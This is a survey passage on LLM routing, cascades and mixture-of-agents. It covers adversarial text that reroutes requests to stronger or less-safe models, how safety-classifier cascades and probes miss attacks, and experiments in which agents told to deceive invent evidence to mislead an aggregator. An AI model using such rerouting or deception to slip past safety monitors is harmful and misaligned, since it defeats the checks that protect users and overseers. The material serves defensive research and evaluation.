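Shafran and colleagues studied people who add text to a request to change which model receives it. In their main experiments, these people tried to reach the stronger model, either to get expensive answers at the price of cheap ones or to increase an operator's bill.

They tested the four routers published by Ong and colleagues. With full knowledge of a router, they moved between 73% and 100% of the requests that would have gone to the weak model to the strong one. When they had knowledge only of a different router, they still moved about 70% on average. With GPT-4 as the strong model, this raised accuracy on school mathematics from 62–68% to 85–90%.

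Commercial services varied more in tests from late 2024. On Unify, the added text moved between 79% and 91% of the weak model's requests to the strong model and raised the cost to about 1.7 times the original. On NotDiamond, it moved only 15% to 21%, though that router already sent most requests to the strong model. On OpenRouter, some of the added texts moved every request from a cheap model to GPT-4o, which multiplied the cost by eight, while others had no effect.

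For safety, movement towards the weaker model is usually the greater concern. Shafran and colleagues report that when they attacked a router they did not know, trying to move requests to the strong model, only 1.2% moved to the weak model instead. Because downgrading was a side effect of that attack, the figure does not show that it is hard. When they aimed at the weak model, with full knowledge of the router, they moved between 9% and 80% of the strong model's requests on three of the four routers, depending on the type of question. On the fourth, which uses a fine-tuned language model, they moved at most 5%, and many requests moved to the strong model instead.

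Zhang and colleagues found the same imbalance when they tried Shafran and colleagues' attack and two others on the same routers. When they could see a router's scores, they moved between 86% and 99% of the weak model's mathematics problems to the strong one. Attacks in the other direction, from the strong model to the weak one, had success rates below 60% in most cases. Those that worked did large damage, and the most vulnerable router's score on the mathematics problems fell from 38 to 15, close to the weak model's 14. The same router's harm rate rose to 73% when the steered prompts were harmful. The security firm Adversa claims that adding a short phrase can make GPT-5's router send a harmful request to a less secure model. Zhang and colleagues repeat this claim but did not test it.

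A defence has to be cheap, because a router saves no money if protecting it costs as much as running the strong model. That is a reason not to have a large model inspect or paraphrase every request, and paraphrasing can also make the final answer worse. A cheaper defence is to flag text that looks unnatural. In one of Shafran and colleagues' tests, such a filter caught 97% of the altered requests, with 3% false alarms. After they changed the attack to produce more natural text, the same filter caught none.

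General-purpose safety filters did not help much either. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, one flagged almost every request, including harmless ones, and another did no better than chance. Letting the four routers vote did not help. Nearly every altered request still reached the model the attacker wanted, because text that misled one router usually misled the others. Voting protects against independent errors, but these routers had all learned from similar data.

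RerouteGuard is a small model that compares a new request with four ordinary ones and takes a majority vote on whether it belongs with them. This takes about 0.009 seconds, less than any of the routers it protects. It detected over 99% of altered requests in a test that used the same three attack methods as its training data, though with different wording. When attackers could use the filter's feedback, those who saw only its scores never succeeded, but those with full access to its internals still rerouted 26% to 32% of requests.

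Operators can also watch for accounts whose requests reach the most expensive model unusually often. But Shafran and colleagues point out that some people have difficult questions, and that an attacker can open new accounts. A limit on each account also wouldn't stop a user who wants the weak model, because that user's requests look cheap.

An operator also has to decide what to do with requests that the filter flags. Shafran and colleagues mention rejecting them or sending them to the weak model. Using the weak model works against an attacker who wants expensive answers without paying for them, but it helps one who is looking for a less careful model. Sending flagged requests to the strong model would give the first attacker those expensive answers. Rejection works against both attackers, but it also blocks some honest users. RerouteGuard wrongly blocked about 4% of a set of difficult but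 legitimate questions.

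## Cascades and learning to defer

Unlike a router, a cascade runs its first model before deciding whether to run a second. The theory behind that decision starts with a simpler case where a program can only answer or decline.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a program reads handwritten digits and can hand any of them to a person. Handing one over has a cost c, measured in errors, so c = 0.1 means that ten handovers are as bad as one misread digit. If the program's best guess is right with probability η, answering has an expected cost of 1 − η and declining has a cost of c. The program should therefore decline when 1 − η > c, or

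η < 1 − c.

With c = 0.1, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. This is Chow's rule, after C. Chow, whose 1970 paper examined the trade-off between errors and rejections.

In a two-model cascade, the second model can also be wrong. Write η₁(x) and η₂(x) for the probabilities that the first and second models answer input x correctly, and c for the extra cost of calling the second. Keeping the first answer has an expected cost of 1 − η₁(x), and deferring has one of 1 − η₂(x) + c. Deferral is better when

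η₂(x) − η₁(x) > c,

that is, when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds the cost of the call. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that no other rule does better for two fixed models. A wrong decision costs the difference between the gain and c, so mistakes on borderline inputs hardly matter. If the second model is always right, η₂(x) is 1 and the formula becomes Chow's rule.

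Most cascades use a simpler rule based only on the first model's confidence, deferring when it is below a threshold. The table compares the two rules for c = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.7, assuming the first model's confidence is accurate.

| Question | First model right | Second model right | Best rule | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin? | 0.75 | 0.95 | Defer | Keep |
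| Which horse will win tomorrow? | 0.20 | 0.21 | Keep | Defer |
| What is the capital of France? | 0.99 | 0.99 | Keep | Keep |

The confidence rule runs the second model on the horse race, where neither model can do well, and skips it on the medical question, where it would have helped. The best rule is hard to use in practice because it depends on how well the second model would do, and the surest way to find that out is to run the second model, which eliminates the computation the cascade was meant to save.

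### When confidence is enough

The confidence rule works as well as the best rule if both rank the inputs in the same order, meaning that the second model adds more on inputs where the first is less likely to be right. This holds when the second model is equally reliable on every input. It also holds when the second model corrects half of the first model's errors at every level of difficulty, because the gain is then (1 − η₁(x)) ÷ 2, which falls as η₁(x) rises.

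Jitkrittum and colleagues identified three practical settings in which the confidence rule falls short, and tested each with image classifiers. As far as they knew, no one had identified such settings before.

In one, the second model is a specialist. The first model was trained on all the categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while the second was trained mainly on the 119 categories of dog. The confidence rule sent the second model any photograph on which the first had low confidence, including many without a dog. A cascade of language models would make the same mistake if it sent a difficult tax question to a medical model.

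Noisy labels cause a different problem. When the researchers gave random labels to the training images in up to 25 of 100 categories, both models did badly on those categories. The first model had low confidence there, so the cascade used much of its budget on images that the second model couldn't classify either.

The last setting is distribution shift, where the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was trained on. Some categories had 500 training images and others only 50, but all were equally common in the test set. The larger model handled the rare categories better, and the first model's confidence did not reflect this advantage.

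In all three settings, a deferral rule learned from data did better. The researchers recorded which of the two models was right on a set of held-out images, then trained a small network to use the first model's output probabilities to predict the difference in correctness, so the decision to defer doesn't require running the second model. The learned rule helped little or not at all when both models were generalists and the data was clean and balanced, and it sometimes picked up patterns in its training images that did not carry over to new ones.

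### Results for language models

A good signal of the first model's errors is worth little if the second model makes the same ones. A theorem in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) relates a cascade's error rate to both. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two models' error rates, r the share of questions deferred, and D a variable that is 1 for a deferred question and 0 otherwise. Then

error = (1 − r) e₁ + r e₂ − Cov(D, first model wrong) + Cov(D, second model wrong).

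The first two terms give the error rate of a cascade that defers at random. The covariances measure how strongly deferral is associated with each model's errors.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, the first model gets 300 wrong and the second gets 150 wrong. The cascade defers 300 questions to the second model, including 200 that the first model got wrong, so 100 of the first model's errors remain. If the second model fails on 45 of the deferred questions, its usual rate, the total is 145 errors, slightly fewer than the 150 it would make by answering every question. If the deferred questions are hard for both models and the second fails on 120 of them, the total is 220. The confidence signal is equally good at finding the first model's errors in both cases.

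*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* reports that the second covariance is usually much smaller than the first, so the first is a good guide to a cascade's value. In one experiment, the best cascade started with Llama 3.1 405B, a mediocre model on its own, because it was better than the alternatives at checking its own answers.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, found that shared difficulty matters more in longer cascades. Across eight models and five benchmarks, two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not help in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. When Bouchard simulated very accurate confidence scores that reflected only the current model's errors, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the benchmarks. The gain vanished when the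 scores also reflected how hard a question was for all the models, even though they were just as accurate about the current model.

Bouchard's results also allow a comparison between the usual rule and scores trained to predict the benefit of deferral. The best trained score beat the best simple measure of token probability on three benchmarks and lost on two, always by less than a point. This suggests that the usual rule is nearly enough for general-purpose language models, as the theory predicts.

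A cascade depends on a usable confidence signal. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested models with at most about one billion parameters as the first stage. In 32 of 35 combinations of models and datasets, the models gave nearly all the probability to the tokens they produced, whether the answer was right or wrong. Sampling the same model several times was more informative. On one multiple-choice question, a model that seemed certain of "D" answered D, A, B, D and C in five attempts. Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning, and deferring when it was high raised accuracy by up to 50 points. This method failed with Gemma3-1B, which repeated the same wrong answers, so the cascade did not defer those questions. Each test used only 20 to 50 questions, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

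Sampling also costs money. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, calculate when it pays. Suppose one answer from the large model costs γ times as much as one from the small model, and the cascade draws k samples from the small model for every question and defers a share r. It costs k + rγ per question, against γ for always using the large model, so it saves money only if

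γ > k ÷ (1 − r).

A cascade that takes ten samples from the small model and defers 30% of questions saves money only if a call to the large model costs more than 14.3 times as much as one small-model sample. In one test on school mathematics, semantic entropy detected the small model's errors well, with an AUROC of 0.87, and beat random deferral by up to nine points. But the large model was only about twelve times the size of the small one, so if cost grows in proportion to size, using the large model for every question would have been cheaper than the cascade.

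Pishehvar and colleagues also distinguish between a signal predicting that the small model is wrong and predicting that the large model would be right instead. Both models succeed on easy questions and fail on the hardest, so deferral helps most on questions of intermediate difficulty. The number of reasoning steps in a problem's solution therefore predicted the benefit of deferral no better than chance. They recommend checking whether a signal predicts better than a simple estimate of difficulty. On one set of arithmetic problems, counting the digits and operations in the question did as well as semantic entropy, without running any model.

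Asking a model to state its confidence can fail too. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) simulated cascades for marking students' work. Gemini Lite's stated confidence varied so little that no threshold brought the cascade close to the larger model's accuracy.

### Learning to defer

Learning-to-defer methods train a rule for deciding when to hand an input to another model or a person. One-stage methods train this rule together with the model, while two-stage methods train only the rule, after the models and experts are fixed.

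Training together can help because the model no longer has to be good at everything. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of two kinds of scan, and a radiologist reads the first kind correctly 95% of the time and the second 60%. A small model can learn to be a generalist that reads both kinds with 85% accuracy, or a specialist that reads the first with 60% and the second with 95%. Alone, the generalist is more accurate, averaging 85% against the specialist's 77.5%. But if the radiologist reads the first kind of scan and the model reads the second, the team is right 90% of the time with the generalist and 95% with the specialist.

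This requires records of the expert's decisions during training, and the model may work poorly if a different radiologist takes over. A company that rents a finished model also cannot do it. Two-stage methods avoid retraining the model. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which each expert has a penalty that combines its errors with a fee for consulting it. A function called the rejector assigns every input to one of the experts. The rejector uses only the input, so the system works like a router whose components may include people.

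A cascade can also end with a person. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a cascade that keeps the first model's answer only if its confidence is above one threshold and its uncertainty is below another. Otherwise a larger model takes over, and if it is also too uncertain, it abstains and a human decides.

Training a rejector directly on its mistakes is difficult because a small change in its scores usually changes no decision, so the count of mistakes gives the training algorithm no direction for adjusting the scores. Researchers therefore replace the count with a smooth loss and try to prove consistency, meaning that a rejector which approaches the minimum of the smooth loss also approaches the lowest possible loss from its decisions.

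Montreuil and colleagues extend this guarantee to inputs that somebody has altered slightly to mislead the rejector. Suppose the main model's expected cost is within ε₀ of the best achievable, and the rejector's smooth loss is within ε₁ of its minimum. Under their conditions, the worst-case cost of deferral exceeds the best achievable by at most

ε₀ + K × ε₁,

where K is a constant that depends on the choice of loss. The comparison is with the best rejector facing the same alterations, so the bound does not promise a low cost. It also assumes that the alterations are numerically small, like faint changes to the pixels of an image, and leave the experts' own answers unchanged. A user who rewords a request to a language model can easily go beyond both limits.

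The researchers compared SARD, a method based on this theory, with earlier two-stage methods. The table's last two columns give each method's worst result under the kinds of manipulation tested.

| Task and measure | Earlier method, normal inputs | SARD, normal inputs | Earlier method, altered inputs | SARD, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (accuracy) | 72.8% | 67.0% | 13.4% | 49.8% |
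| Predicting house prices (error, lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Finding objects in photographs (average precision) | 44.4 | 43.9 | 9.7 | 39.0 |

The 13.4% figure comes from steering images to a deliberately weak expert. Under the same kind of manipulation, SARD's accuracy was 64.8%. Robust training can therefore keep most inputs away from the weakest component, though here it lowered accuracy on normal images by about six points. The experts in that test were simulated and the networks were small, so the results are weak evidence of how much a similar method would protect a system of language models.

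### Errors that never reach the second model

A cascade can fail badly even when nobody manipulates the deferral rule. Suppose its first model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 92 and complies with 8. It is confident in 6 of those 8 replies, so the cascade sends them straight to the user. The cascade defers the other 2 to a second model, which can correct only those 2 even if it is perfect.

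For any two-model cascade, the harm probability is

P(first answer kept and harmful) + P(request deferred and second answer harmful).

The second model affects only the second term. The first term, here 6%, is a floor that a better second model or an added third model does not lower. An operator can lower it by improving the first model, finding a better signal, or raising the threshold so that more requests move on.

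An imperfect second model can make the system worse. Suppose the first model is also unsure about 10 of its 92 correct refusals, so the cascade defers 12 requests in all. If the second model complies with 20% of these 12, it adds 2.4 harmful replies on average to the 6 already sent. The total of 8.4 is higher than the 8 the first model would have given alone.

*WebOverlay* (2026) measured this kind of bottleneck in a system that detects pop-ups covering web pages. The researchers put a lightweight detector in front of their main model and tested the pair on 2,364 pages. When the detector halved the main model's workload, it also discarded about a third of the real pop-ups, which the main model could not recover. They recommend running the main model on every page when a missed pop-up matters.

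Raising the threshold helps if the first model is slightly less confident in its errors than in its correct answers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a cheap judge that compares two answers and passes uncertain cases to GPT-6. On difficult pairs, where the worse answer was the more elaborate one, the cheap judge was wrong in 26 of the 151 cases in which its confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, but in only 5 of the 354 in which it was 0.99 or above. With a threshold of 0.99, the cascade therefore matched GPT-6's accuracy, but it sent 76% of the difficult pairs to GPT-6. On prose without a reference answer, the judge's confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors, so no threshold helped.

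Some confident errors would remain even if a cascade deferred them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors a cheap judge shared with other judges were most frequent among its most confident verdicts, which a cascade accepts without deferring. Sending those verdicts to a second judge that makes the same errors would add cost and correct little.

### Confidence in an answer and confidence in its safety

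Most of these experiments measure confidence that an answer is correct, but a correct answer can still be dangerous. If a user asks how to make a poison, a capable first model may give its instructions a 97% chance of working, and a cascade with a threshold of 0.8 would return them without calling the second model. As the first model gets better at answering such questions, its confidence may rise, and the cascade would then pass fewer of them to the second model.

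This distinction is hard to see in the warfarin example because the harmful reply is also wrong. A good estimate of whether a reply is correct therefore gives some protection in that case, but it gives none against instructions that are accurate and harmful.

The best deferral rule extends to harm by adding a second gain. Let h₁(x) and h₂(x) be the two models' harm probabilities, and let one harmful answer count as much as B ordinary errors, in addition to any error it contains. The same comparison of expected costs then gives deferral when

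η₂(x) − η₁(x) + B × (h₁(x) − h₂(x)) > c.

Suppose both models are equally likely to be correct, c is 0.05 and B is 50. Deferral is worthwhile if the second model's probability of harm is more than 0.001 lower than the first's. A correctness score doesn't measure this difference, so the cascade needs a separate estimate of harm and should be able to defer because of it even when the first model has high confidence in its answer. Deferral is the wrong response if the second model is more capable but no less likely to cause harm, since it may produce a better version of the harmful answer.

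### Cascades of safety classifiers

The two kinds of confidence are the same when the components are classifiers that only judge whether a text is harmful, because the correct answer is then the safety verdict. *Exstill* (2026) describes such cascades at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in which a check that uses little compute screens all the relevant traffic and a stronger one examines a small part of it.

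*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a cascade of this kind could gain. The paper uses two safety classifiers from Meta, with one billion and eight billion parameters, and scores them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are harmful. On one test set the small classifier scored 0.67 and the large one 0.71. A perfect deferral rule would have scored 0.81 while using the large classifier on 5% of the texts. It would have beaten the large classifier because the small one is sometimes right when the large one is wrong.

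SafeRoute tries to approach this ideal by learning which texts the small classifier gets wrong and the large one gets right. One example is a question about hiding a body in the video game *Hitman*, which the small classifier wrongly flagged as harmful. SafeRoute reuses the small classifier's internal representation of the text, so the decision takes little computation. Averaged over six test sets, its choices of when to use the large classifier had an F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.35 for a rule based on the small classifier's uncertainty. That uncertainty contains no direct information about the large classifier's strengths, so the simpler rule often ran the large classifier when doing so didn't change the result.

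SafeRoute's overall accuracy was close to that of the large classifier alone but well short of the ideal. When the researchers also gave it the large classifier's representation, its choices improved, but the system became slower than using the large classifier for everything.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's cascade for screening conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A second classifier examines only the conversations that the first one flags, before the system refuses anything. A false alarm at the first stage therefore only adds computing time, so the operator can set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The first classifier took a third as much computation to run as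 the second, but it accounted for about 77% of the total because it ran on everything.

That version cut computing costs by a factor of 5.4 compared with a single strong classifier, though more than half of the saving, a factor of three, came from a cheaper second-stage model. People paid to attack the systems found serious weaknesses at almost the same rate in both, about 0.009 per thousand attempts, but this comparison rests on only five weaknesses in the cascade and two in the single classifier. Experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, also found methods that worked on the cascade across many questions.

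The first stage of the final version is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. This system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and in 1,700 hours of testing nobody found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google cascade that uses a probe with two thresholds to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and the rest go to a language model. With about 8% of requests deferred, the cascade had a lower error score than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. However, the margins of uncertainty were wide, and the score weighted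 a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so an operator who cared more about missed attacks might prefer other thresholds.

The width of the middle band controls how many errors the second stage can correct. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports that a wider band sends more texts to the stronger classifier and lets fewer harmful ones through. The band also needs to surround the threshold in use. If a text counts as harmful above a score of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 defers scores from 0.10 to 0.20, while a margin of 0.15 defers everything from 0 to 0.30. Since most ordinary texts have low scores, the wider band can defer enough of them to remove most of the saving.

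The bottleneck here is that the second check never sees harmful texts that the first one passes as safe. In separate tests, the first stage of OpenAI's biology monitoring for GPT-5, described earlier, caught 96% of biology conversations, and the second caught 84% of dangerous content. If those rates held when the stages ran together and their misses were independent, the pair would catch about 81% of dangerous content. A perfect second stage would raise this to only 96%.

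Distribution shift can lower that ceiling sharply without affecting the second stage. Kramár and colleagues tested a standard type of probe trained only on short prompts. It missed 10% of the attacks in short prompts and 88% of those in very long ones, whereas the language model missed 6% of the long ones. A cascade built on that probe would have let through many long attacks that its second stage could have caught. A redesigned probe, also trained only on short prompts, missed 3% of the long attacks, but it missed 42% of a separate set of short attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

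## Blending written answers when one member deceives

In a cascade, the second model never receives the answers that the first one keeps, whereas the last model in a mixture-of-agents receives every draft from the layer before it. The last model can correct bad drafts, but they can also mislead it. The original design relied on every member cooperating, and Wolf and colleagues tested what happens when one does not.

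### From drafts to an answer

Suppose a 3-3-1 system receives the warfarin question. The proposers A, B and C write the first drafts. Three second-layer models, which may be A, B and C again, read all three drafts and write new ones. The aggregator then writes the final answer from the second-layer drafts.

Each model in the next layer draws its answer from its own distribution p(y | x, y₁, y₂, y₃), where x is the request and y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the previous layer's drafts. A first-layer draft reaches the aggregator only through the second-layer drafts. But all three second-layer models read it, so a single mistake can appear in every draft the aggregator sees. A second-layer draft goes to the aggregator without any other member checking it.

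Wang and colleagues found that the system scored much higher when the aggregator wrote a new answer than when the same model chose the best draft. The merged answers resembled the better drafts more than the worse ones. A model that writes good drafts isn't always good at merging them. The system won 63.8% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval when WizardLM-2 8x22B, an open model, wrote the drafts, but 52.9% when WizardLM merged drafts from six models. The design is also slow to respond, because the aggregator can't start writing until every earlier layer has finished.

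### Several different models or one good one

The original claim for the design was that a group of open models could beat the best closed one. In 2024, Wang and colleagues built a three-layer system from six open models. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 65.1% on AlpacaEval, against 57.5% for GPT-4o, the previous leader. Length control corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. They attributed part of the gain to the differences between the models, and reported that a model often improved its answer after reading drafts worse than its own.

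In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) questioned the value of mixing different models. Their method, Self-MoA, samples one strong model several times and has an aggregator merge the results. With six drafts from WizardLM, it scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval, while a two-layer mix of six models with the same aggregator scored 59.1%.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that six drafts from different models (61.3%) beat six from the same model (56.7%), but that advantage depended on which single model Wang and colleagues used for comparison. They apparently sampled Qwen1.5-110B, since they also list 56.7% as its score as the proposer. WizardLM scored 63.8% in the same role, which was higher than the mix's score.

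In more than 200 experiments, Li and colleagues found that better drafts and more varied drafts both help, but that quality usually matters more. Measured on a common scale, quality had 1.4 times the effect of variety on general knowledge questions, 1.7 times on mathematics questions and 3.2 times on code questions. Adding a weak model increases variety but lowers average quality.

They also built a test to favour mixing, using questions from three subjects and three small models, each the strongest in one subject. The best mix scored 60.0%, compared with 59.7% for six drafts from the best all-round model. Taking all six drafts from the specialist in each question's subject scored 62.7%, but this requires knowing the subject in advance, which amounts to putting a perfect router before the aggregator.

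Later results depend on the task and on how the system combines the answers. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) is among the most favourable to mixing. On its formal logic tests, eight agents built on different models beat eight agents built on the best single model by up to 14 percentage points. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) reports that a pool can be too diverse, and that even the best router it tested rarely improved on the base model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 67 models and found that a diverse group beats repeated samples from one model when the members are equally good. On tasks with checkable answers, though, combining models rarely beat the best single one.

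Chen also proves that if a system always returns one of its members' answers, it must be wrong whenever all of them are. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no router or vote among them could have exceeded 94.8% accuracy. An aggregator that writes a new answer is not bound by this limit, although nothing guarantees that it will do better.

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that the dispute is really about the aggregator. Let M be the average quality of the drafts, O the average quality of the best draft for each question, and μ the quality of the best single model. A mixed group beats that model only if the system captures more than

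(μ − M) ÷ (O − M)

of the gap between an average draft and the best one. If M is 0.6, μ is 0.7 and O is 0.8, it has to capture half. In their tests on 42 tasks, a judge that picked one draft from a mixed group had a win rate of 0.81 against a single model, while merging the drafts had one of 0.18. This is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found when they compared picking with merging. Part of the gap came from the scoring, because the judges that picked the drafts overlapped with those that graded them. With independent judges, the effects kept their direction but shrank by more than half.

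The choice of proposers also affects safety. Self-MoA leaves out weak models, but if the one model it samples is compromised, so is every draft. A mix exposes the user to more models that could be compromised, but drafts from the honest models may outweigh those from a bad one.

### The experiment with seven agents

Wolf and colleagues measured how well that works in a 3-3-1 system. The first two layers usually contained WizardLM, Mixtral-8x22B and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (Llama 70B), which was usually the aggregator as well.

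The first task used 500 hard questions from QuALITY, a reading test with four answers per question and passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Agents in the first two layers read the passage and wrote hints without naming the answer. The aggregator saw the question and the second-layer hints but not the passage. Without hints, Llama 70B got 46.2% right, above the 25% expected from guessing.

The prompt marked the correct answer for truthful agents, so the all-truthful system's accuracy of 97.4% shows that the agents could convey an answer they already knew. It is much weaker evidence that they could find the answer by reading.

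The researchers used two kinds of deceptive agent:

- A promoter receives the same prompt as a truthful agent, except that it marks a wrong answer as correct. It argues for that answer without any instruction to deceive.
- An opposer also learns which answer is supposedly incorrect, and that one is in fact correct. The prompt tells it to argue for the first and against the second, and allows it to depart from the passage.

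Besides accuracy, they recorded the deception success rate, the share of all questions on which the aggregator chose the answer that the deceptive agents promoted. They also counted how many wrong answers the system corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong, relative to a baseline.

In the second task, AlpacaEval, a deceptive agent in the second layer was instructed to persuade readers that the earlier drafts were wrong, and was allowed to invent studies, news articles and people as evidence.

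### What one deceptive agent costs

On AlpacaEval, the system scored 49.2% when all its agents were truthful. When the researchers told one second-layer agent, Llama 405B, to deceive, the score fell to 37.9%. Llama 70B alone scores 38.1%, a difference well within the margin of error, so the six other model runs no longer improved the score.

An aggregator that ignored all drafts would be a dictator, and its win rate would be 38.1% whatever the other agents wrote. By this measure, blending with one deceptive agent was about as good as not blending, and blending with no deceptive agents was much better. But a win rate measures how much a judge likes an answer, so it may not reflect the damage a planted falsehood does.

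In one of the paper's examples, such a falsehood affects the final answer. A user asks what soil suits a cactus. The truthful drafts recommend loose soil that drains well, while the deceptive agent cites invented research in favour of clay and silt. The final answer calls the matter an ongoing debate and suggests mixing the two kinds of soil. In another example, a user with 12 eggs drops two and eats five, and the deceptive agent argues at length that 5.8 are left. The aggregator answers five. It could do that sum itself, but on cactus soil it deferred to evidence it couldn't check. A compromise between right and wrong advice can still be wrong, and the error would matter more if the question were about a drug such as warfarin.

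The reading test produced the largest drop, from 92.8% to 44.3% with a single opposer. (A table in the same paper puts the starting figure at 97.2%.) The aggregator chose the opposer's answer on about half of all questions, which accounts for nearly nine in ten of its errors. Several conditions combined to produce this result: each agent saw only part of the passage, the opposer ignored the first-layer drafts, and the aggregator was Mixtral, which proved easier to mislead than Llama 70B.

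| Passage | Opposer reads earlier drafts | Accuracy, Llama 70B as aggregator | Accuracy, Mixtral as aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent has all of it | Yes | 87.8% | Not reported |
| Split among the agents | Yes | 80.2% | 68.7% |
| Split among the agents | No | 68.5% | 44.3% |

In the mildest of these cases, one opposer, arguing against the truth, reduced accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%. A promoter in the same position, sincerely supporting an error, reduced it only to 96.4%.

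A linear pool is a useful baseline for these drops. If the aggregator gave each of its three drafts a fixed weight of one third, changing one draft could alter the probability of the right answer by at most a third, so accuracy could fall by at most 33 points. The largest observed drop was 48.5 points. A majority vote among the drafts would not have reduced accuracy as long as the two truthful agents were right. The aggregator gave the opposer's text more influence than either rule would, somewhat as a logarithmic pool gives more influence to a member with extreme probabilities.

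### Position, number and size

Wolf and colleagues studied the effect of deceptive agents' positions by placing three of them in different parts of the system. All six agents below the aggregator had the full passage.

| Position of the three deceptive agents | Accuracy with promoters | Accuracy with opposers |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 66.7% | 23.2% |
| Second layer, reading the truthful drafts | 87.2% | 64.2% |
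| Second layer, ignoring the truthful drafts | 32.0% | 9.0% |

When deceptive agents in the second layer read the truthful drafts, they did less damage than those in any other position, even though they are closest to the aggregator. Wolf and colleagues conclude that an agent deceives less effectively when its prompt contains truthful text. When the agents ignored that text, the second layer became the most dangerous position.

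The first row is more surprising. Accuracy fell to 23.2% with opposers in the first layer, even though all three second-layer agents were truthful, had the whole passage and knew the right answer, and the aggregator read only their drafts. The second-layer agents' prompt included an instruction to take the earlier explanations into account, and they evidently passed on enough of the deception to mislead the aggregator.

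The AlpacaEval score fell as more agents in the second layer turned deceptive, from 48.3% with none to 43.8% with one, 38.1% with two and 24.7% with three. Mixtral was the first to turn deceptive. Three deceptive drafts were considerably worse for the aggregator than no drafts. On the reading test, accuracy was 8.2% when all six agents below the aggregator acted as opposers.

A larger aggregator helped on one task but not clearly on the other. With one opposer and the full passage, accuracy was 71.8% with an 8-billion-parameter aggregator, 87.8% with 70 billion parameters and 91.8% with 405 billion. On AlpacaEval, one deceptive agent lowered the scores of the three sizes by 6.2, 4.5 and 4.5 points, respectively. These drops differ too little to establish a trend.

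Wolf and colleagues also conclude that stronger models are more dangerous when they deceive, but this rests mainly on one model. Making the 405-billion-parameter Llama deceptive lowered the score by 11.3 points, the largest drop. The smallest model, with eight billion parameters, lowered it by 7.0 points, while the larger Mixtral lowered it by only 4.5.

### Removing the deceptive agent

When the passage is split among the agents, removing one agent also removes its part of the text. This was tried in four cases, each with one deceptive agent that ignored the first-layer drafts.

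| Aggregator and deceptive agent | Accuracy with the agent's draft | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, promoter | 82.6% | 97.8% |
| Llama 70B, opposer | 68.5% | 94.0% |
| Mixtral, promoter | 70.2% | 96.4% |
| Mixtral, opposer | 44.3% | 89.4% |

Misleading text therefore did far more harm than missing text. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because these truthful agents knew the answer and could give useful hints without the missing text. If only one agent had the user's prescription, removing that agent might leave the others guessing.

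*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) reports that removing suspected agents reduces performance in systems whose agents have specialised and interdependent roles. Across five kinds of attack, two defences that removed such agents had average task completion rates of 0.83 and 0.78. The paper proposes keeping the agent in the group and instead detecting and correcting malicious behaviour in the model's internal activity, which restored performance almost fully. This method requires access to the model's internals, which a developer who rents a model does not have.

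### Four defences and the honest majority

In real use, nothing marks the draft an aggregator should remove. Wolf and colleagues tested four ways of identifying that draft from the text alone. The methods were partly inspired by the election of the Doge of Venice, which alternated rounds of voting with the drawing of lots to limit any faction's influence.

Dropout & Vote runs the aggregator seven times, once on each possible selection from the three drafts (three single drafts, three pairs and the full set), and uses the most common answer. This works only for questions with a fixed set of answers.

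Dropout & Cluster handles free text. It also produces seven answers, then uses another model to turn each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It sorts the answers into two groups by the similarity of these lists, and the aggregator writes the final answer from the answers in the larger group.

Cluster & Filter sorts the three original drafts the same way and discards the smaller group, so it needs only one aggregator run. Cluster & Prompt keeps all the drafts and tells the aggregator which group each belongs to.

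The table gives results against one deceptive agent. The first three columns of figures show accuracy on the reading test with a split passage, where the agent ignored the other drafts. On AlpacaEval, it read the earlier drafts and argued against them.

| Defence | Mixtral, opposer | Mixtral, promoter | Llama 70B, opposer | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 70% | 69% | 37.9% |
| Dropout & Vote | 61% | 85% | 82% | Not applicable |
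| Dropout & Cluster | 80% | 94% | 90% | 50.1% |
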